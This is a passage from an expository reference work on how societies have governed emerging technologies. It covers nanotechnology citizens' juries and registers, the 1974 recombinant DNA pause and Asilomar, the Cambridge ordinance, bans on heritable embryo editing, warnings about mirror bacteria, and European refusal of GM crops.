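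Britain tried a citizens' jury first. NanoJury UK brought together 20 randomly chosen people in Halifax, in the north of England, for five weeks in 2005. Its sponsors included Greenpeace, The Guardian and a Cambridge University nanotechnology centre. After questioning expert witnesses, the jurors asked for plain-English labels, more safety testing and more openness about public spending. They also wanted public money spent on long-term health and environmental problems. Officials heard the recommendations but had not promised to act on them, and it is hard to find a decision the jury changed.

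The most ambitious American attempt was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, which considered the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) report in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* that organisers at six universities recruited 74 people through advertisements and paid them $500 each. Participants read a 61-page briefing, met face to face for a weekend, joined nine two-hour online sessions with people from the other sites and a range of experts, and then met for a second weekend to write recommendations. The group was roughly representative of the country, though somewhat more liberal and educated.

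The groups at all six sites doubted that regulation was adequate, and some wanted a new agency. Five groups wanted funders to prioritize treating disease over enhancement, and five wanted fair access to the new technologies. The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 percent before the forum to 66 percent afterwards. With 74 participants, that is a change of about a dozen people, and there was no control group. Still, the drop suggests that participants did not simply absorb the experts' enthusiasm, since over the same period more of them came to believe that most scientists were confident about the benefits.

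The forum had no power over policy. Organisers told recruits that they would produce recommendations for policymakers, but there was "no formal or direct linkage" to any decision, according to *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter about the event. The forum was a university research project, and no official had agreed to receive and respond to its conclusions.

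A British exercise the same year had more influence. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, asked members of the public about possible medical uses of nanotechnology before it invited research proposals. Participants favoured prevention and early diagnosis, and the council used their views when it wrote the call for proposals. The decision was small, but the council controlled the money and had not yet committed it when it consulted the public.

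In France, activists refused to debate nanotechnology because they believed the decision to develop it had already been made. The National Commission for Public Debate, an independent body that usually organises debates on projects such as railways and power lines, planned 17 meetings between October 2009 and February 2010, all open to the public. Activists, many of them inspired by a Grenoble group called Pièces et main d'œuvre, shouted down speakers and forced the commission to abandon or cut short several meetings. Some later sessions took place behind closed doors, with the public following online. The activists argued that taking part meant accepting nanotechnology. France had already been funding it for years, and a large research centre had opened in Grenoble in 2006.

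The protesters had a point about the timing, but their protests also kept people who wanted to speak from being heard. Many of those who were heard asked for labels, traceability and more safety research. France later created a compulsory register of nanomaterials, but Parliament had already made this a goal in a law of August 2009, two months before the first meeting.

### Why balanced information may not bring agreement

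Advocates of public engagement often assumed that people would become more favourable to nanotechnology as they learned more about it. Surveys seemed to support this assumption. In one American sample, 81 percent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of those who were not.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested the assumption in an experiment reported in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) and later published in *Nature Nanotechnology*. In December 2006 they surveyed about 1,850 American adults online. Around 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its benefits and one on its risks, in random order. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores being more favourable.

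The average score was almost the same with the information (2.65) as without it (2.66), because two opposite shifts nearly cancelled out. The researchers had also measured people's values. "Hierarchical individualists" are comfortable with authority and dislike restrictions on markets, while "egalitarian communitarians" worry about inequality and put more weight on collective welfare.

| Group | Definition only | Definition and balanced information |
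|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The two groups hardly differed without the extra information, but with it they moved apart, each towards the view of technological risk usual among people with its values. Kahan and colleagues concluded that familiarity had not caused the favourable views in earlier surveys; people with individualist values were more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it.

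The effect was modest, with each group's average moving by 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 4. The team also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant result in the predicted direction. And reading two paragraphs alone is very different from a month of discussion. At the Citizens' Technology Forum, each site agreed on recommendations, though the organisers had asked for a consensus and the participants were volunteers.

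Two follow-up experiments suggest that the way people receive information affects their views of nanotechnology. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that people tended to side with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values. People's opinions moved closer together when experts who shared their values appeared on both sides. But describing nanotechnology as a way to reduce other dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater, made nanotechnology itself seem riskier.

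### From voluntary reports to binding rules

While these debates went on, regulators did not even know who was making what. Britain and the United States first asked companies to report this voluntarily.

The British environment department's scheme ran from September 2006 to September 2008 and received 13 submissions, 11 from companies and two from universities. The EPA opened a larger programme in January 2008. By that December, 29 companies had sent in information on 123 materials, but only four had agreed to join the more detailed half, which involved developing new test data. The agency estimated that about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market were missing from the programme. It concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

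Low participation in the voluntary schemes is not surprising, because a company that reported a material took on paperwork, risked revealing trade secrets and invited scrutiny that competitors avoided by not reporting. The schemes produced some useful information, but they mainly showed that companies would not volunteer it. In 2017 the EPA imposed a one-off reporting requirement on companies that made or processed certain nanoscale chemicals.

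France's register began in 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form must declare it or face a fine of up to €3,000 plus a daily penalty. The register received more than 3,400 declarations in its first year, covering about 500,000 tonnes. Distributors also have to report in France, and one company may file many declarations, but the gap with Britain's 13 is far too large for that to explain all of it.

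Since July 2013 the EU has required cosmetics companies to put the word "nano" in brackets after any nanomaterial in the ingredient list. The Royal Society and the Halifax jury had asked for something close to this, though the EU law can't be credited to either of them. Enforcement has been patchy. French inspectors reported in 2018 that most of the cosmetics they tested contained nanoparticles that the label did not mention.

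The strictest measure was the EU's ban on titanium dioxide in food. Food companies had used this white pigment, which consists partly of nanoparticles, for decades in sweets, chewing gum and sauces. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority found no clear reason for concern, but in 2021, with new studies available, it said it could no longer rule out damage to DNA. France had already suspended the additive in 2020, and the EU ban followed in 2022, with a six-month transition. American and British regulators still allow the pigment, and a joint expert committee of two United Nations agencies reaffirmed in 2023 that it was safe at the levels people eat.

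The ban came through ordinary food law, as part of a programme to re-examine old additives. That partly supports an argument by Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott against special rules for nanotechnology. They point out that a product made with nanotechnology is not necessarily more dangerous than one that does the same job without it, and argue that regulators should judge the product. But regulators then need to know which products contain nanomaterials, and existing laws often did not provide that information. The usual American response to new technologies has been to adapt old statutes and add guidance and voluntary programmes, according to *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024).

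### Was this collective control?

The case does poorly on the first of the four questions, about who decided and for whom. Research funders and officials made the important choices, and citizens could only advise them. Participants in the juries and forums were reasonably diverse, but nobody had authorised them to decide for anyone else.

The answer to the second question depends on the decision. The funders' choice of materials science redirected the whole field, but they did not present it as a choice on society's behalf. The titanium dioxide ban stopped one use of one material. Labels and registers mostly showed people what was already on sale. The voluntary schemes failed almost completely to bind those who would profit from ignoring a decision. The later European rules did bind companies, within narrow limits. All of these rules can be revised. The food authority corrected itself when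 it changed its position between 2016 and 2021, although the science remains disputed.

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University take a much more favourable view of the history in a 2023 commentary in Nature Nanotechnology, which they summarised in The Conversation. In their account, nanotechnologists consulted a wide range of people, including some with no technical background, and the resulting partnerships, standards and international programmes "laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive". They think AI developers have failed to learn from this. Maynard co-chaired the US government's working group on the environmental and health effects of nanotechnology, so he has first-hand knowledge but is also partly assessing his own work.

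Their main measure of success is that the technology flourished. *NNI at 20 years*, a retrospective on the US initiative, makes a similar case, estimating that products dependent on nanotechnology brought in about $3 trillion worldwide in 2020. But a technology can flourish without the public having any control over it. Jones's history also makes the figure hard to interpret, because chipmakers were already miniaturising computer chips well before nanotechnology became a political project, and would surely have continued without citizens' panels.

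Some campaigners are also unsure that the debate was time well spent. The World Economic Forum (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who said "we probably lost ten years" by worrying about nanotechnology as a whole instead of working out which parts of it were a concern.

The best evidence for Maynard and Dudley's view is that nanotechnology provoked no broad public backlash, only opposition in a few places such as Grenoble. Kahan and colleagues had warned that it could meet the same resistance as nuclear power. Early engagement may have helped prevent this. But over 80 percent of the Americans in Kahan and colleagues' survey had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and the machines that had frightened people in 2000 were never built, so most people had little reason to take a side.

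## Gene splicing and heritable human editing: limits set by scientists, then by law

Campaigners never won a halt to nanomaterial production, but molecular biologists postponed certain experiments of their own in 1974 because nobody could show that they were safe. Scientists and their main funder set the first limits on genetic engineering. Governments set most of the limits on heritable edits to human embryos, and some legislatures acted long before the technique existed.

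### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, combined bacterial genes with the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such molecules got into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Berg had not planned to put them into bacteria. He stopped anyway because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

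By the summer of 1973, other researchers had moved a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice, and in April 1974 he gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One member, David Baltimore, later recalled that there were some experiments "we didn't want to see them done at all", as Issues in Science and Technology reports. The group's open letter appeared in *Science* that July. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

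- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

The letter was less strict about DNA from animal cells. Some of that DNA resembles the genetic material of tumour viruses, so the group advised scientists not to undertake such work lightly, according to the history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

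The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but by all accounts everyone complied. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them, so they had little to gain from secret ones.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had very little data on the risks. Most agreed that the research should resume under strict safeguards, except for a few experiments that were too dangerous for the facilities of the time. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the two principles they settled on: scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

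The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines gave every type of experiment two ratings. The physical rating ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. The biological rating, from EK1 to EK3, set how weak the bacteria had to be. At EK2, on average only one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

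The guidelines also included a procedure for changing them. As researchers gained experience and found no sign of danger, the NIH relaxed the rules in stages from the end of 1978. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. That does not make the pause a mistake, since nobody could have known this in 1974 and it delayed most researchers by only a few months. But it means the safeguards were never tested against the kind of organism they were designed to contain.

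### Why scientists complied

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and many of the field's leaders signed the letter. The signers asked colleagues to join them in giving up a short list of experiments for a limited time.

The NIH could enforce the guidelines through its grants because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost several NIH grants as a result.

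There was also little money at stake, though this was changing quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, the first well-known company based on the technique, opened in 1976. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Congress considered several bills that would have covered these companies but passed none. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily.

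The race to make human insulin in 1978 showed how uneven the rules had become. The guidelines required the strictest containment for cloning the human gene, so a Harvard team had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech and its partners built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover, and won the race. With much more money at stake, voluntary compliance might not have lasted, but the NIH relaxed the rules before this was tested.

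Scientists also wanted to keep others from setting the rules. Berg wrote that those at Asilomar had a stake in this and in the research going forward. Self-regulation worked partly because legislation was a credible threat.

### Residents decide in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, did not leave the matter to scientists. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which some of its own biologists opposed. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said.

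Two weeks later, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments rated P3 or P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by a group of radical scientists. The council also set up a board of residents to advise it, and later extended the moratorium by three months.

The city manager chose board members with no experience of biology research, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens would set the members against one another, according to a letter to the council from the City of Cambridge (1976). Cambridge Day reports that the members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would.

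The board unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than the NIH required. Dalton reported at the time, in *DNA, Eventually*, that Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by another 90 days but the council agreed to only 30. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance based on the board's recommendations. Laboratories had to train their workers in safety and include technicians on the committees that oversaw the research, and a city biohazards committee oversaw the laboratories. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance was law and applied no matter who paid for the research.

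The controversy led Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, to move his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York, according to Gizmodo, and he went on to develop important methods for isolating genes. But the ordinance did not drive the industry away, since Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Issues in Science and Technology attributes much of this success to the trust that public participation built, though having Harvard and MIT in the city probably mattered more.

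The Cambridge board had more influence than the nanotechnology juries because an elected council had stopped the research and was waiting for the board's advice. The board's members were no more expert than the jurors in Halifax, but Harvard and MIT had to persuade them. Residents of several other cities, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego, also worked out local rules rather than simply adopting the federal guidelines.

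### What Asilomar left out

Critics thought the scientists at Asilomar had defined the question too narrowly. The scientists discussed how to keep dangerous microbes inside a laboratory, but not biological weapons, the genetic modification of crops or people, or who would profit. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private.

Berg replied that these possibilities were still far off, while researchers were already planning experiments that might make people ill. He wrote that the organisers had accepted that others would deal with the remaining issues "as they became imminent and estimable". He also pointed out that more than a tenth of those present were journalists, who could report everything, including the quarrels.

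A three-day meeting probably couldn't have dealt with all these subjects, and the risk to laboratory workers was urgent. But waiting until an issue is imminent carries the risk described in the Collingridge dilemma. The journalists could report the scientists' decisions to the public, but the public had no say in them. Cambridge's board did give residents a say, though it too concentrated on safety.

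Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for disputes about values, such as whether to alter human embryos. Scientists in 1975 agreed on the goal but disagreed about the risk. He thought that if people disagreed about the goal, a conference would end in acrimony, and compromise might be possible only through politics and majority rule.

### Laws against heritable editing

Most gene therapy changes cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the changes. Heritable editing changes eggs, sperm or early embryos, which can pass the edits on to later generations.

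Some countries banned heritable changes before CRISPR, the tool that made editing cheap and fairly easy, arrived in 2012. Germany made them a crime in 1990. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on human rights and medicine, allows changes to a person's genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. About 30 countries have ratified it. Germany and Britain never signed it, but both prohibit heritable changes under their own laws.

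Governments could act this early because the main objection did not depend on predicting side effects or how well heritable editing would work. According to *Rewriting the human genome, rewriting human rights law?* (van Beers, 2020), a recurring idea behind these laws is that heritable editing conflicts with human dignity, justice and equality. There was also no industry to resist a ban.

The United States has no criminal law against heritable editing. Instead, since late 2015, Congress has put a clause in its annual spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial involving an embryo with a heritable modification. Nobody can legally run such a trial without going through the FDA, so the clause works as a ban, but it lapses unless Congress renews it each year. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

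Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, carried out the fullest survey of these policies. They looked at 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* gives the main counts:

| Policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Countries |
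|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 |
| No clear policy found | 31 |

Governments have been much less strict about editing embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. Of the 96 countries with relevant documents, 11 explicitly allowed such research, 23 prohibited it and 56 had no policy on it.

The survey is good evidence of what governments have written down, but weaker evidence of what they would enforce. Its documents include guidelines and codes as well as laws. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), in *Response to Levrier*, say they sorted countries by the wording of the texts and did not examine each policy in its national context. Darnovsky and Hasson belong to the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group critical of heritable editing, though they published the texts they relied on so others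 could check them.

### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A third child followed in 2019. His aim was to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV usually needs to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics can already keep a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. The girls therefore faced unknown risks for very little medical benefit.

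China had prohibited editing human embryos for reproduction since 2003, but only in health ministry guidelines without criminal penalties. Professional norms did not stop He Jiankui either. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly. After he announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, scientists around the world condemned the experiment.

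In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. The court found that he and two colleagues, who received lighter sentences, had forged ethical review documents. China then amended its criminal code, which now forbids implanting edited or cloned human embryos into people or animals, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. The amendment took effect in March 2021, and the most serious cases carry up to seven years in prison.

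Japan had the same gap in its law. Researchers who broke its guidelines on embryos could lose public funding, but the Science Council of Japan warned that if someone repeated the Chinese experiment there, the editing would not be a crime. A government panel backed a criminal ban in December 2025, and parliament passed one on 17 July 2026, more than seven years after a scandal that nearly everyone condemned. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*, anyone who implants an edited embryo faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. Basic research remains legal, but researchers must submit their plans and wait 60 days, and the government can order changes or stop the work. The ban takes effect on 24 July 2027, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* (2026).

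### Calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They included Baylis, two of the inventors of CRISPR methods and Paul Berg, 45 years after his first letter. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, justified the decision and had broad agreement among its own people. This went well beyond the 1974 letter, which did not mention public agreement.

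No such international agreement followed. British and American scientific academies set up a commission, and the World Health Organization appointed its own panel. One of the commission's backers, Victor Dzau, told Scientific American that it would advise on whether the technique was safe and how people could use it, not on whether they should. The panel had a wider brief, but both bodies could only advise.

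In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human editing. Their members develop treatments for existing patients, and another scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments. They therefore had a commercial reason to support a limit, which is unusual for an industry and probably makes the limit stronger.

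### Companies that want to edit embryos

A few start-ups now have the opposite interest. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that in 2025 three companies, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

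NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin's work in New York. Its scientists take stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease-causing mutations and test which editing tools can repair the mutations. Tie says the company only wants to prevent disease and will move slowly. She hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban on FDA review. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks such companies are not being honest about their motives and are really in the business of improving babies.

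The technique is also getting better. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos has caused large unintended changes, possibly even the loss of whole chromosomes. A newer method, base editing, changes a single DNA letter. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports on two studies that used base editing on human embryos with unprecedented precision, though scientists say major obstacles remain. If scientists overcome them, the safety argument for the bans will weaken, and the bans will depend more on the moral objection.

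Some people think the bans are already a mistake. Madsen Pirie of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that prohibition creates the privilege it is meant to prevent, because rich parents can travel to countries where editing is allowed. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, worries that people will travel to unregulated clinics. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of another edited child since the three in China, so neither problem has appeared yet, and Pirie's claim that "we can't stop it" is premature.

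American regulators also can't threaten to withdraw NIH grants, the tool that worked in the 1970s. Since 1996, Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos or puts them at risk, so private investors pay for this work instead.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists have recently tried to set a limit even earlier. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Proteins in all known organisms are built mainly from left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms of these molecules.

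In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might be extremely dangerous. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try to build one, and funders not to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

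At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which research on mirror-image biology to restrict. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and researchers who work on them do not want a ban on mirror bacteria to cover these molecules too. The hardest case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It would help to produce these drugs, but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium.

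### What held each limit up

The four questions bring out large differences between these limits.

| Limit | Who decided? | Could it stop the work? | Whom did it bind? | Could people revise it? | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 pause | A small group of scientists | Yes, for two kinds of experiment | Nobody, though scientists complied | Yes | Professional norms |
| NIH guidelines | Scientists and a federal agency | Yes | Researchers with NIH money | Yes, and the NIH soon did | The main funder |
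| Cambridge ordinance | An elected council, advised by residents | Yes | Laboratories in the city | Yes | City law |
| Bans on heritable editing | Legislatures and ministries | Yes | Everyone in countries with penalties | Yes | Criminal law, moral revulsion, weak demand |
| Mirror-bacteria call | A group of scientists | Only if others agree | Nobody | Yes | Professional norms, no demand yet |

Cambridge comes closest to collective control as this reference defines it, but its decision applied only within one city, so any laboratory that disliked it could move, as Maniatis did. The bans on heritable editing apply much more widely, and elected legislatures passed many of them. They are the best example here of countries deciding not to use a technology.

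It is hard to know how much of this restraint is due to the law, because so few people have a strong reason to break it. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If one parent carries a single copy of a harmful dominant mutation, each embryo has a one in two chance of escaping it, so with five embryos the chance that at least one is free of it is

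1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 97 percent.

Embryo testing cannot help the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis. It also fails some couples who produce few embryos or lose the pregnancy. Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who donated embryos to Origin and invested in it, told NPR that they got only one healthy embryo through IVF and lost it to a miscarriage. But such families are too few to support a large industry.

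Demand could grow if editing offered parents taller or cleverer children. That is still distant, because thousands of genes affect such traits, each only slightly. But companies already sell tests that rank embryos for height and IQ, so some parents are interested. In the United States, the ban on FDA review would end if Congress left one clause out of a spending bill, so a company that wanted to serve these parents would not need to persuade Congress to pass a law in its favour.

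## Genetically modified crops: how public refusal worked and what it cost

The scientists at Asilomar left genetically modified (GM) crops off their agenda. These are plants whose DNA breeders have changed in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Companies began selling them on a large scale in 1996, and most early varieties either survived a particular weedkiller or made their own insecticide. American farmers adopted them within a few years. Most of Europe refused to grow them, and the European Union approved no new ones from 1998 to 2004, even though large companies wanted to sell them and most scientists thought they were safe to eat.

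### Two ways to regulate the same plant

In 1986 the United States decided to regulate biotechnology under existing laws instead of passing a new one. A White House policy, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, divided the work among three agencies that already regulated similar products. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a plant could become a pest, the EPA would regulate plants that make insecticide, and the FDA would oversee food safety. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat most food from GM plants like any other food. Companies usually consult the agency before selling a new variety, but they don't have to.

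European governments instead regulated the process of genetic modification. Under a 1990 directive, every genetically modified organism, whatever its purpose, needed approval before anyone released it into the environment. A company applied in one member state, the other governments could object, and if they did, all the member states voted. Laws passed in 2003 required companies to trace GM ingredients and to label food if more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient was GM.

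Marchant and colleagues, who also opposed special rules for nanotechnology, think the European approach is irrational. Breeders can make a crop resistant to herbicides by genetic engineering or by mutation breeding, which exposes seeds to chemicals or radiation and causes many unknown mutations along with the useful one. European law strictly regulates genetic engineering but exempts mutation breeding. The science writer Matt Ridley, in *The EU reset threatens Britain’s one clear Brexit win on gene editing*, gives the example of Golden Promise, a barley created by mutation breeding that organic farmers may grow.

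The weakness of the American approach is that old laws may not cover a new product. The Department of Agriculture's powers covered plants made with DNA from plant pests, so in 2011 the department told the company Scotts that it could not regulate a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass made without such DNA. Approving a crop for only one use also did not keep it out of others. In 2000, StarLink maize, which regulators had approved only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells, and food companies had to recall hundreds of products. Even so, American farmers kept planting GM crops, which now make up more than 90 percent of the country's maize, soya and cotton.

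### Supermarkets refused before governments did

British shoppers did not object to GM food at first. In February 1996 two supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and the chains sold about 1.8 million cans.

The mood changed after two events that year. In March the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that it could not. Marchant and colleagues write that this did long-term damage to British regulators' credibility. That autumn the first American GM soya arrived in Europe, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against it. In August 1998 a scientist, Árpád Pusztai, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society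 later judged his study flawed, but by then supermarkets had already begun to remove GM ingredients. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, removed them from its own-brand products in 1998. The larger chains followed in 1999, and the tomato purée also went off sale.

Supermarkets had a commercial reason to drop GM ingredients. The early GM crops mainly helped farmers, so shoppers saw little benefit. Suppose a tenth of a shop's customers would go elsewhere to avoid GM ingredients and the rest do not mind either way. The shop gains by dropping those ingredients if its profit from that tenth exceeds the extra cost of non-GM supplies. A determined minority can therefore get a product taken off the shelves for everyone.

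Governments followed in June 1999, when Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The European Commission could have pushed approvals through but chose not to. No law required the resulting moratorium, which lasted until May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn.

Buyers also stopped some GM crops in the United States. Monsanto, the largest developer of GM seeds, dropped two crops that no regulator had refused. It withdrew a GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other companies stopped using it, and it shelved a GM wheat in 2004 because farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

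But shoppers refused GM products only where they could see them. The EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it GM, to feed animals, and farmers can sell the meat, milk and eggs without a GM label. Few shoppers know about this feed, and replacing it would be expensive.

### GM Nation? and the farm trials

In 2003 the British government consulted the public before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The debate, called GM Nation?, ran for about six weeks in June and July, with a budget of about £500,000 and an independent steering board. According to Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament, it combined six regional launch meetings, paper and online feedback forms, and focus groups. Local groups organised between 400 and 700 further meetings, according to the Open University, and people sent in about 37,000 forms. The ten focus groups, which met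 at the start of the debate and again at the end, excluded anyone who knew much about GM crops or had taken part in the controversy.

The steering board found that people were generally uneasy about GM, saw little reason to grow the crops soon, and distrusted both the government and the multinational companies involved. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* recounts that the board also reported that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged with the subject. Greenpeace wrote in *The politics of GM in the UK* that 86 percent of participants firmly opposed growing GM crops in Britain.

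This figure is a poor guide to what the country thought, because people who cared about the subject were much more likely to fill in a form. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) describes a MORI survey, commissioned immediately after the debate by researchers who evaluated it, in which only 36 percent opposed GM food. Even fewer supported it, and many had no firm view. The industry's trade body went further, claiming that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the forms. GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*, a press article on a campaign site, reports that the steering board's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. Açık Radyo's *GM crops?* adds that the trade body's own chairman had sat on the board and had not dissented from its report.

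The focus groups are better evidence than the forms because campaigners could not flood them. Their members also grew more concerned, but there were only ten groups. The debate was badly timed, because it ended just before the government published a review of the science and months before the results of the largest field trials.

Those trials, the Farm Scale Evaluations, tested whether the weedkillers used with herbicide-tolerant crops would harm wildlife. Researchers split about 60 to 70 fields for each crop in half. Farmers sowed one half with the GM variety and sprayed its matching weedkiller, and managed the other half, sown with an ordinary variety, in the usual way. The researchers then counted weeds, seeds and insects. In October 2003 they reported that the GM beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds, seeds and butterflies than the ordinary crops. GM maize had more weeds than ordinary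 maize, but most farmers had sprayed the ordinary maize with atrazine, a strong weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. A later analysis found that GM maize would probably still have an advantage, though a smaller one, over ordinary maize grown without atrazine.

Greenpeace correctly objected that the trials ignored cross-pollination and human health. But because the question was narrow, the researchers could answer it clearly, and their answer gave the government grounds it could use under EU law, which allowed a country to oppose a crop because it harmed the environment but not because the public was uneasy.

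In March 2004 the government said it would oppose growing GM beet and oilseed rape but would accept GM maize with conditions. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it, saying the conditions and delays had made it uneconomic. The government's decision matched the field results for each crop, so the trials clearly influenced it. The effect of the GM Nation? debate is harder to see, because the government never promised to follow it. It probably made ministers more cautious, and companies probably learned from it that few shops would buy the crop.

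### Refusal and trade law

Countries that wanted to refuse GM crops also had to deal with those that exported them. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a United Nations agreement of 2000, the exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of a living GM organism meant for release, such as seed. The importing country can then study the risks and accept or refuse the shipment. It may refuse even when the science is uncertain, and may consider some social and economic effects. Grain for food, feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure, in which countries post their decisions in a shared database. About 170 countries have joined, but the United States, Canada and Argentina, all major exporters of GM crops, have not.

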